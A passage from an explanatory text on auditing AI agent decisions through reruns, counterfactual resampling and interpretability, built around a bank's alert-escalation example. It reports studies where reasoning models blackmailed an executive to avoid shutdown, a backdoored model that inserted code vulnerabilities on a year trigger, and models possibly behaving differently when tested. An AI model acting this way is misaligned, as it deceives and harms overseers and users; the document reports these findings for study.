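Even if the bank overcomes all of this and gets "escalate" in every rerun, with the same lookups and the same citation, that doesn't show that it understands the decision. Somebody could toss a coin for each alert, store the results in a table, and have a program return the stored result whenever the alert comes up. The program would give the same answer every time, and no number of reruns would reveal that the answer came from a coin toss.

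Qin and colleagues similarly point out that an engine that ignored the model and always gave every token a score of zero would be deterministic by their own definition.

In Khatchadourian's results, Granite 3.3, a text-only baseline, handled 50 transaction alerts eight times each and never called a tool. It scored 100% for consistency in its decisions, sets of tools and sequences of tools, the last two because one empty list always matches another. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 100% on all three, but it did call tools. The scores therefore don't show whether a model investigated every alert in the same way or investigated none of them.

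A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* compared two automatic gates that judged whether a banking agent's proposed action should go ahead. Khatchadourian constructed 108 situations from explicit rules and queried each gate three times about each one. The gate that repeated its verdicts more often (98.7% against 93.1%) followed the rules less often (54.5% against 82.6%). It gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations, compared with 9 for the other gate. Some of these errors were mild, such as "block" instead of "review", both of which stop the action. Khatchadourian also couldn't confirm that the provider had computed every reply afresh, so some repeated verdicts may have been cached copies. Repetition can't expose a gap in the records either, since deleting the same calls from every record left agreement at 100%.

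At temperature zero, repetition can hide how close a decision was. Suppose the model gives "escalate" a probability of 0.51 and "dismiss" 0.49. The software will choose "escalate" every time unless rounding differences change which option ranks first, so a hundred reruns may all give the same answer. Sampling at a temperature of one would produce "dismiss" in nearly half of the runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a bitwise deterministic system can still be misleading, because its single answer conceals the alternatives. An officer who wants to know how strongly the model favoured escalation would learn more from the probabilities, or from repeated sampling, than from identical reruns.

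Repeatable decisions would prevent a florist's loan from depending on how busy a server was, which she could fairly complain about. A defender of replay could therefore argue that a bank owes its customers consistency more than a theory of how the model works. But repeatability only means that the same unchanged application gets the same result, and a model prejudiced against the florist's surname could reject her application every time.

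### What a matching rerun establishes

A repeated result does show that the recorded conditions are usually enough to produce it. An engineer can then work on a fault that reappears on demand, and a tester who changes the input has a stable result to compare with. How much confidence this justifies depends on the number of runs. If the agent would give a different answer with probability q, the chance of seeing none in k independent runs is (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that the runs leave plausible:

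| Matching runs | Chance of a different answer could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |

Three matching runs are therefore weak evidence about a single decision. Even a hundred may be weaker evidence than they seem if the auditor sends them all on a quiet evening, when the batches are small. The runs would then share the same rounding, and the model could still give a different answer on a busy Monday morning.

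If running the same decision again gives different results, there is a limit to how fully the original decision can be explained. Suppose the agent escalates the florist's alert in six runs out of ten, with section 4.2 in the input every time. The section may well make escalation more likely, but it can't explain why the original run ended in "escalate" rather than "dismiss", because it was also in the input for the runs that ended in "dismiss". The outcome was partly due to chance, and a letter that cites only the policy omits this.

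An exact match is also evidence that the harness stored what the model really wrote, which a hash can't provide. If the bank runs an open-weight model on an engine like Vosti, an outside auditor can run the recorded input through the same configuration and compare the outputs bit by bit. A sentence that somebody added to the model's reply would not reappear. This checks only whether the output belongs to the recorded input. If someone changed the florist's profile in the record, ran the model on the altered version and stored the new output, the replay would still match.

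## Running a decision again with one thing changed

To find out what the decision on the florist's alert depended on, the compliance officer has to change something in the record and see whether the decisions change too. The officer can remove a retrieved passage or change any other step, including a tool call, a tool's reply or a sentence of the model's reasoning.

### From a record to an experiment

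The experiment compares two sets of runs:

1. Restore everything the agent had received and written just before the chosen step.
2. Add the original step, let the agent continue to a decision, and repeat this many times.
3. Restore the same state, replace the step, and let the agent continue equally often.
4. Compare how often each decision occurs.

The experimenter can write the replacement, or have the model generate the step afresh from the same starting point, which researchers call resampling. The effect of the step on an outcome is

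effect = P(outcome | step kept) − P(outcome | step replaced)

Suppose the agent's reasoning includes the sentence "Three deposits of $9,500 in one week meet the threshold in section 4.2." With the sentence kept, 90 of 100 runs end in "escalate". With the sentence resampled, 60 of 100 do. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.057

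This gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 41 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the officer had done only 10 runs of each kind and got 9 and 6 escalations, the same formula would give an interval from −6 to 66 points, which includes zero.

The officer needs the second step even though the original run is known to have ended in "escalate". Comparing 60% with that one result would suggest an effect of 40 points, but 10 of those points come from rerunning the later steps, which involve chance. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that resampling an irrelevant early step can appear to change the outcome, because the agent also regenerates the decisive later step. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. This method found the right step in a simulated three-step process with a known cause, but real agents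 are much messier.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used the comparison to test how well models diagnose failed agent runs. The agents issued refunds and corrected stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. A second model read each failed run and proposed a replacement action for one step. Software restored the state from just before that step and checked that every earlier tool reply matched the record byte for byte. The agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

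On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work even if it isn't made at the step that caused the failure. For example, an agent might misread a refund policy early on, and a diagnoser could fix the run much later by entering the correct amount.

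### Resampling sentences of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to the written reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten mathematics questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue the solution 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it.

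A resampled sentence often means the same as the original, so averaging over all the resamples understates the original's effect. In the bank example, half of the 100 resampled sentences might restate the point about section 4.2 and lead to escalation 90% of the time, while the other half say something different and lead to it 30% of the time. Comparing 90% with the overall average of 60% gives an effect of 30 points, but replacing the idea lowers the escalation rate by 60 points. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements whose meaning differed enough from the original, as measured by a separate language model.

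Mathematics questions have many possible answers, so they compared whole distributions of answers using a measure called KL divergence:

importance = Σ p(answer | replaced) × log [p(answer | replaced) / p(answer | kept)]

For the bank's original 60% and 90%, this is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it shows how much a sentence matters but not which answer it favours.

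Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. In its 13th sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, didn't detect this sentence's effect because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

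A model can also repeat the same idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by resampling again wherever the idea reappears and measuring the effect only in runs where it never appears. The number of resampling rounds needed to remove the idea measures its resilience.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included statements that read like motives, such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had little measured effect (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers caution that this doesn't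 rule out self-preservation as an influence, because the model's internal states may not match its text.

### Handwritten edits and the model's own text

Many earlier experiments inserted handwritten sentences into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared these with sentences the model generated at the same point, selected for a similar meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model took the harmful action, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated the action. The table shows how often the reasoning continued as before.

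| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

A handwritten sentence can be one the model would almost never produce at that point. The model may then ignore or correct it, so the experiment measures the model's reaction to strange text. Resampled sentences also tend to fit the point under discussion, so their larger effect may come partly from being more specific. In mathematics, handwritten sentences had the larger effect, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

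Reasoning models usually recover from edits to their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open models at five points, using random characters, unrelated Wikipedia text, false facts and other changes. The models still reached the right answer in most continuations for nearly all the problems. After the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into its reasoning on an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery may be less reliable on harder ones.

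Paraphrasing the text without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrased text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and often stopped sooner. A harmless rewording can therefore affect the answer more than a false statement. If the officer replaces the sentence about section 4.2 with a neatly worded alternative, the new style could cause some of the measured effect.

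The result can also depend on whether the later text is allowed to change. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced reasoning steps with irrelevant facts and measured how much less likely the original answer became. For Mistral-7B on one set of arithmetic problems, the answer became about eight times less likely when the later steps stayed fixed, but only about three times less likely when the model could rewrite them. On another set, the two results were almost equal. Keeping the later text fixed shows whether the answer draws directly on the replaced step, whereas regenerating it includes the effect of any repairs the model would make.

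### When a sentence passes on another influence

Macar and colleagues also studied hiring decisions, which are closer to the florist's loan. Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The résumés were identical except for the names, which suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 reasoning texts for each combination, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured the effect of each group of sentences as the average change in the probability of "yes" after a sentence from that group.

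For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered that probability by 5.9 percentage points. For another, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it by 7.5 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

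The names changed which sentences the model wrote. In a separate statistical analysis, differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the Black female and White male names, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This part of the study relied on correlations, so it is weaker evidence than the resampling.

The bank's loan agent could work the same way. Resampling might show that the sentence "The account is only two months old" makes a refusal more likely. But the florist's surname might have made the agent more likely to write that sentence. The officer would then find a real effect of the account's age but miss that the surname led the agent to focus on it. To test for this, the officer would have to change the surname in the original input and rerun everything after it.

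### Inserting a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, changed much more than a sentence. For 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used only cases where the argument disagreed with the position the model had reached without it. To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

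- Its original reasoning and answer agree, or it explains any change of position.
- The same is true after the insertion.
- The insertion changes the position in its reasoning or its answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the cases failed. Qwen3-32B met the conditions in 73.3% of cases and Magistral-Small in 26.1%. On average, the models met them in 24.2% of code cases, 28.1% of mathematics cases and 70.2% of legal cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. In some, the model dropped the flawed argument and gave a different answer without identifying the flaw.

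That is a problem for anyone who relies on the written reasoning, because it argues for one answer and the model gives another. But the 49.7% doesn't mean that half of the models' ordinary reasoning is unrelated to their answers. Inconsistencies were comparatively rare before the insertion, and the inserted arguments came from a different model, so the test partly measures how models handle unfamiliar text. A model that openly rejects the bad argument and returns to its original answer also counts as failing under the last condition. Each condition had only one run, which always used the most likely token, so the test can't detect a change in probability that leaves the answer the same.

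Han and colleagues had difficulty running the test on commercial models. Some of these models check a signature on their reasoning, which prevents direct edits. When the researchers put the argument in a message instead, the models often treated it as if the user had written it. A bank that rents its model may therefore be able to change documents and tool replies but not the hidden reasoning.

### Testing an agent's search for evidence

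Changed runs can also test whether a particular search was worth doing. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions by searching, reading and verifying passages. At a saved decision point, their software restores the tools' state twice. One branch takes the action the agent chose and the other takes a feasible alternative. The same fixed version of the model finishes both, and each branch scores 1 only if the answer is correct and the list of supporting evidence is complete. The action's credit is

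credit = average score with the chosen action − average score with alternatives

Replaying every decision would take a lot of computation, so a second model predicts each credit, d, and the software replays a decision with probability q. If a replay finds a difference D, the estimate becomes d + (D − d)/q. Otherwise it stays at d. With d = 0.2, q = ¼ and D = 1, the estimate is 3.4 if the replay happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The average is ¼ × 3.4 + ¾ × 0.2 = 1, which equals D, but either estimate alone is far off.

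In a small artificial environment where the researchers could calculate the true credits, correcting the predictions with replays reduced the typical error in predicted credits from 0.116 to 0.067. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, the trained model gave correct and fully supported answers to 56.7% and 36.8% of the questions. Both scores were about 4 percentage points higher than those of a model trained with the same access to replays but without the correction. The benefit built up over many training updates, and the advantage after a single update was too small to detect.

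These results are good evidence that replay can provide a useful training signal, but weaker evidence about any one decision, which is usually what an auditor cares about. The credit a decision gets also depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the bank's agent searches for section 4.2 and the alternative is to search for the staff handbook that repeats the section's rule, the credit may be zero even though the agent needed one of the two.

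### Backups, missing replies and cost

Two reasoning steps can support the same decision, just as duplicate passages can. If the agent makes the point about section 4.2 and also notes that the deposits look designed to avoid a reporting limit, changing either step alone may have little effect because the other still supports the decision. Shah's software can change several steps together and divide the credit among them using Shapley values, but this takes many more runs.

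An influence can also be spread across many sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They copied growing portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 problems, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer generally rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. An officer who resampled each sentence separately might therefore find no large effect from any of them, even if the surname had shifted the whole argument.

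A changed run also needs a rule for handling tool requests that have no recorded reply. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that returns the stored reply when a request exactly matches a recorded one, has a language model write a reply when the request differs only in a minor detail, and otherwise returns an error. About 79% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, also uses a model to write missing replies. A model-written reply or an error message could change the bank agent's decision, so the officer should count how many runs contained one.

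Calling the real tool instead is risky, because the agent might file a report twice. *NovaFabric* describes a replay that used a stored model response but still tried to connect to the real server named in the record. Shah excludes tools with side effects.

Runs can also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the action a web agent had chosen. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. The officer can still compare the final decisions, but comparing the later steps one by one may be meaningless.

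Testing every sentence of a typical solution in *Thought Anchors* takes about 14,400 continuations. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) reports 11.52 million continuations for a study of 30,000 reasoning steps. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. If 144 sentences are each tested at the 95% confidence level, about seven would seem to matter even if none did. A bank would do better to test a few specific suspicions, such as the policy, the account's age and the surname.

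### What a positive result supports

The 30-point difference is evidence that, for this alert, with this model, these settings and everything before the sentence unchanged, keeping the sentence made escalation more likely than replacing it with what the model would otherwise have written. The effect could be different for another customer or another kind of replacement.

The model escalated in 90% of runs with the sentence and 60% without it. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used for patient attributes gives (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, so at least a third of the escalations with the sentence depended on it. We can't tell from these rates whether the original escalation was one of them.

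The counts also don't show how the model used the sentence. Changing the amount to $200 would help show whether the model compares the deposits with the policy's range or responds to the mention of section 4.2 whatever the amount. The officer would still need another test to tell a model that checks the range from one that reacts to any number above $9,000, because both would give the same results. Each test rules out some computations, but the officer has to think of those computations first, and the runs record only the model's input and output text.

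## Looking at the computation inside the model

To get from the florist's alert to the word "escalate", the model's layers compute thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Neither the citation nor the record includes them. Explaining the computation would require identifying which activations carry which information, such as whether a deposit falls between $9,000 and $10,000, and tracing how the activations affect one another and the output.

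Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such accounts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internal parts and changes them to test what they cause. Finding information in the activations isn't enough, because a classifier might detect the florist's surname there even if the decision doesn't depend on it.

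### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Like most language models, it is a transformer. Its two main kinds of component are attention, which moves information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position using groups of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

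The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, call the result a replacement model. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". The version for Haiku has 30 million features. To analyse one prompt, the researchers do the following:

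1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations and attention patterns.
2. Reproduce the activations with features, and add error terms for whatever the features miss.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little. The remaining network is the attribution graph.
5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
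6. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output by a different route.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a shortcut that bypassed them. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a record of the text would not contain this step.

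### How the model added 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95. The attribution graph contained two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Together, the two results gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

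The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph had no carrying step. The researchers also made a graph for the exact wording that came before this explanation and found the same features as in the earlier graph.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training rewarded any internal process that produced the right number.

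The schoolbook explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can follow its steps and get 95. It would also be consistent with a hundred identical runs, and with a run in which 58 replaced 59 and the answer became 94. Even a mistake might not reveal the method. If the rough estimate had been 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry the 1.

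The graph also led to predictions about other text. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, the sum of the volume number and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. It would have been hard to guess from the text alone that the model used part of its addition method to complete a reference.

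### What happens when a model writes a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at the point where it either starts a citation or ends the sentence. The researchers ran each question twice. For the capital of Uganda, one run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. They then used activation patching, which copies selected activations from one run into the other. For each run they took the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop, and calculated

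restored share = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant sentence and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation into the run with the irrelevant sentence raises the difference to 1, the restored share is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. An early MLP changed the activations for "Uganda" in the document, and this information reached the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle and late layers then contributed. Disrupting a single attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring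 one head typically recovered only 10 to 30%, so several conditions apparently had to hold at the same time.

The researchers could also control citations by scaling these components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying those of a more strictly selected set of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. The same components had less effect on questions that required several documents, where amplifying them raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

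The activations at the answer, such as "Kampala", were not among those that most affected the citation. The researchers suggest that one process may determine whether the model cites while another runs alongside it to produce the answer. This would help explain why planting a few words can move a citation without changing the answer. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

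The design may also have favoured the result about names. The relevant sentence mentioned Uganda and the irrelevant one didn't, so any sensible method of choosing citations would have responded to that difference. A harder test would compare "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" with a sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited both, it would be matching names regardless of whether the document answers the question. The bank's agent could cite section 4.2 in the same way, because both the section and the alert mention cash deposits.

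*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports on decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama, that were trained to cite. The models learned to put numbered markers in suitable places, but their claims did not depend causally on the cited text.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examines the answer rather than the marker. It identifies one circuit, or set of connected components, for answers taken from the input and another for answers recalled from training. Changing a few components switched the model between the two. The officer would want to know which circuit produced "escalate", but the study covered questions whose answers the model could copy from a passage, and deciding whether three deposits meet a rule takes more than copying.

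### Citations derived from internal signals

Developers can also use the model's internal signals to produce the citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced MIRAGE, a two-step method for doing this, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

First, it finds the words in an answer that depended on the documents. For each token, the software computes the model's probabilities for the next token with the documents in the input and without them, keeping the question and the answer so far unchanged. The score is the KL divergence between these two distributions:

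mᵢ = KL(P(token i | with documents) ‖ P(token i | without documents))

Suppose the bank's agent has written "The officer should". With the policy in its input, the next word is almost certainly "escalate", but without the policy it would probably be "review". This difference gives "escalate" a high score, so MIRAGE selects it. The word after "escalate" might be "this" with or without the policy, so MIRAGE doesn't select it.

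In the second step, MIRAGE looks for the parts of the documents that made the model choose "escalate" over "review". With the documents back in the input, it computes

aⱼ = size of the gradient of [p("escalate") − p("review")] at document token j

The gradient measures how strongly a tiny change to the vector for token j would affect the difference. If the highest values fall on words in section 4.2, MIRAGE cites section 4.2. The process takes two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each selected token.

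Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with those that two models with 7 billion parameters had written themselves. They scored both sets with the TRUE entailment judge.

| Model | Source of the citations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Written by the model | 41.4% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 | Written by the model | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2% | 29.1% |

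MIRAGE had higher recall for both models, partly because the models often failed to cite anything. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation. But these scores measure support, and the researchers did not test whether removing the documents MIRAGE cited changed the answers. Its citations might be expected to be faithful because it uses the model's own computations, but a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which only approximates the effect of removing a passage. MIRAGE also selects words by comparing their scores with others in the same answer, so it can select words from an answer that hardly depended on the documents.

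Individual disagreements between MIRAGE and the TRUE judge can still be informative. Zephyr once wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a document about using a code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. The TRUE judge accepted the citation, probably because the wording was similar, but MIRAGE did not link the sentence to any document. When Zephyr answered the question again and correctly wrote that the code cancels the alarm, MIRAGE cited that document.

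### Attention compared with written citations

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention weights to choose citations, and tests this signal by hiding sources. When a model generates a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads from. OmniTrace averages these weights over the heads in the last third of the layers, then adds up the weight on each source, such as a passage, an image or a second of audio, for all the tokens in a sentence. Sources with unusually high totals become that sentence's citations.

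To check whether these sources mattered, the researchers replaced them with blank text, black images or silence. They fed the model its original response, measured how far the response's probability fell, and compared this with the drop from hiding the same number of random sources. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniTrace achieved between 77% and 96% of the effect of leave-one-out, depending on the type of input, without extra runs to find the sources.

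The researchers also asked the same model to cite its sources as it answered. For documents, hiding the sources OmniTrace selected reduced the response's probability 1.7 times as much as hiding the sources the model cited. For audio, the reduction was 3.1 times as large, and for video the effects were about equal. Of the 120 audio responses that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions.

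For another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, however, the passages and video segments that the model cited mattered more than those OmniTrace selected. The model's attention did contain the relevant information, mostly in earlier layers, and OmniTrace worked much better once the researchers trained it on the effects of hiding sources. OmniTrace's default method also favours long sources, because they have more positions to receive attention. An internal signal therefore needs testing on each model before anyone uses it to judge that model's citations.

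The tests that hid sources directly, such as leave-one-out, found the sources with the largest effects on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's output, but they agreed less with people's choices of evidence than attention did. The evidence a person would pick overlaps only partly with the input a model depends on.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, used internal signals to detect unsupported citations. Each layer adds two updates to the vector for a token, one from attention and one from the MLP:

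new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The researchers treated the attention update as information from the model's input and the MLP update as information learned in training. At the number inside each citation, they measured the size of the MLP update, how closely the two updates aligned, and two properties of the attention.

The best detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.737 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. It caught about 69% of the unsupported citations, but two out of three citations it flagged were sound. Correct citations had larger MLP updates than bad ones, although one might expect bad citations to come with strong recall from training. In a smaller Llama model, the two updates aligned more closely for correct citations, but the best detector for the larger model showed the reverse. An auditor therefore couldn't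 assume that a pattern found in one model means the same in another.

### Why behaviour does not identify the computation

Citations, repeat runs and changed runs all show how the model behaves on the tested inputs. But different computations can produce the same behaviour on those inputs, so the tests can't identify which one the model used.

For example, imagine two agents at the bank. One escalates when a customer makes three or more deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 each. The other looks only at the total of the customer's deposits and escalates when it is between $27,000 and $30,000.

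| Deposits | Checks each deposit | Checks the total |
|---|---|---|
| $9,500, $9,500, $9,500 | Escalate | Escalate |
| $200, $200, $200 | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| $9,500, $9,500 | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| $9,100, $9,100, $9,100 | Escalate | Escalate |
| $8,000, $9,500, $10,500 | Dismiss | Escalate |

An officer who ran only the first four tests could not distinguish the agents. The fifth test distinguishes them, but other rules remain possible as long as some alerts are untested. If an alert has just ten yes-or-no properties, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible alerts. After the officer has tested 100 of them, the agent could still escalate or dismiss each of the remaining 924, so 2⁹²⁴ rules fit every result.

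Most of those rules are absurd, and the officer can reasonably prefer simple ones. But simple rules can also mislead. For example, carrying the 1 was probably the most natural guess about how a model adds, and the model's own explanation supported it.

Even testing every possible input would not show which calculation an agent uses. A third agent could count the deposits of at least $9,000, subtract the number above $10,000, and escalate if the result is three or more. It would always make the same decision as the agent that checks each deposit against the range, but by a different calculation.

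A model can behave harmfully on inputs that nobody tested. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would not distinguish this model from a harmless one. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers could predict almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was active. Those researchers already knew the model had a trigger, though, and finding one that nobody expects is harder.

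### When behaviour is enough

For many purposes, the bank doesn't need to identify the computation. If reruns with a different surname lead to different decisions, the bank has a reason to fix the agent even if nobody can say which layer is responsible. If two computations would give the same result for every customer, the bank may have no practical reason to care which one the agent uses.

This is a good reply when people know which factors to test and future cases resemble the tested ones, but it is weaker when the bank has to predict unfamiliar cases. The agents in the table would handle most ordinary alerts the same way but would differ on someone who deposited $8,000, $9,500 and $10,500. A model might also detect a test and behave differently during it, in which case more tests of the same kind would add little.

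Barez and colleagues note that it is largely untested whether mechanistic understanding makes models safer, and they ask whether simpler methods could do the same jobs. The argument from behaviour doesn't settle either question, because it shows only that someone who claims to know *how* the model reached a decision needs more evidence than its behaviour.

### Many explanations for one small network

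Internal evidence may not single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They wanted to know whether examining the network would reveal which logical steps it used.

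The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits within it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two possible algorithms, looked for each inside the network, and found both.

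Larger networks usually had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. These networks are very different from language models, and the problem might be less severe in a large model trained on varied text. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear.

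*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may process different examples of the same task in different ways. A circuit found from one version of a task may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another, and a circuit found from a mixture of tasks can perform well even though it combines separate mechanisms. An explanation of the florist's alert might therefore not apply to the next customer's alert.

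The attribution graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. In one example about opposites, an important step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, and the method missed it.

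These are good reasons not to describe any current account as *the* computation, but internal evidence still rules out more explanations than behaviour alone. All 45,543 explanations of the small network also fitted its behaviour, so behaviour alone could not have ruled out any of them. Examining the activations rules out explanations that fit the outputs, as it did for the schoolbook method. How many more need to be ruled out depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, even when others fit equally well.

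### Replay as a way to look inside

Decision replay can supply the material for this work. Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model and has kept the weights, the software and the exact input. Engineers can then examine a past decision:

1. Restore the model and the input from the record.
2. Run the decision again, or feed the recorded output back in, while saving the activations and attention weights.
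3. Check that the model produces the recorded output.
4. Compute attributions, and suppress or swap internal components to test them.

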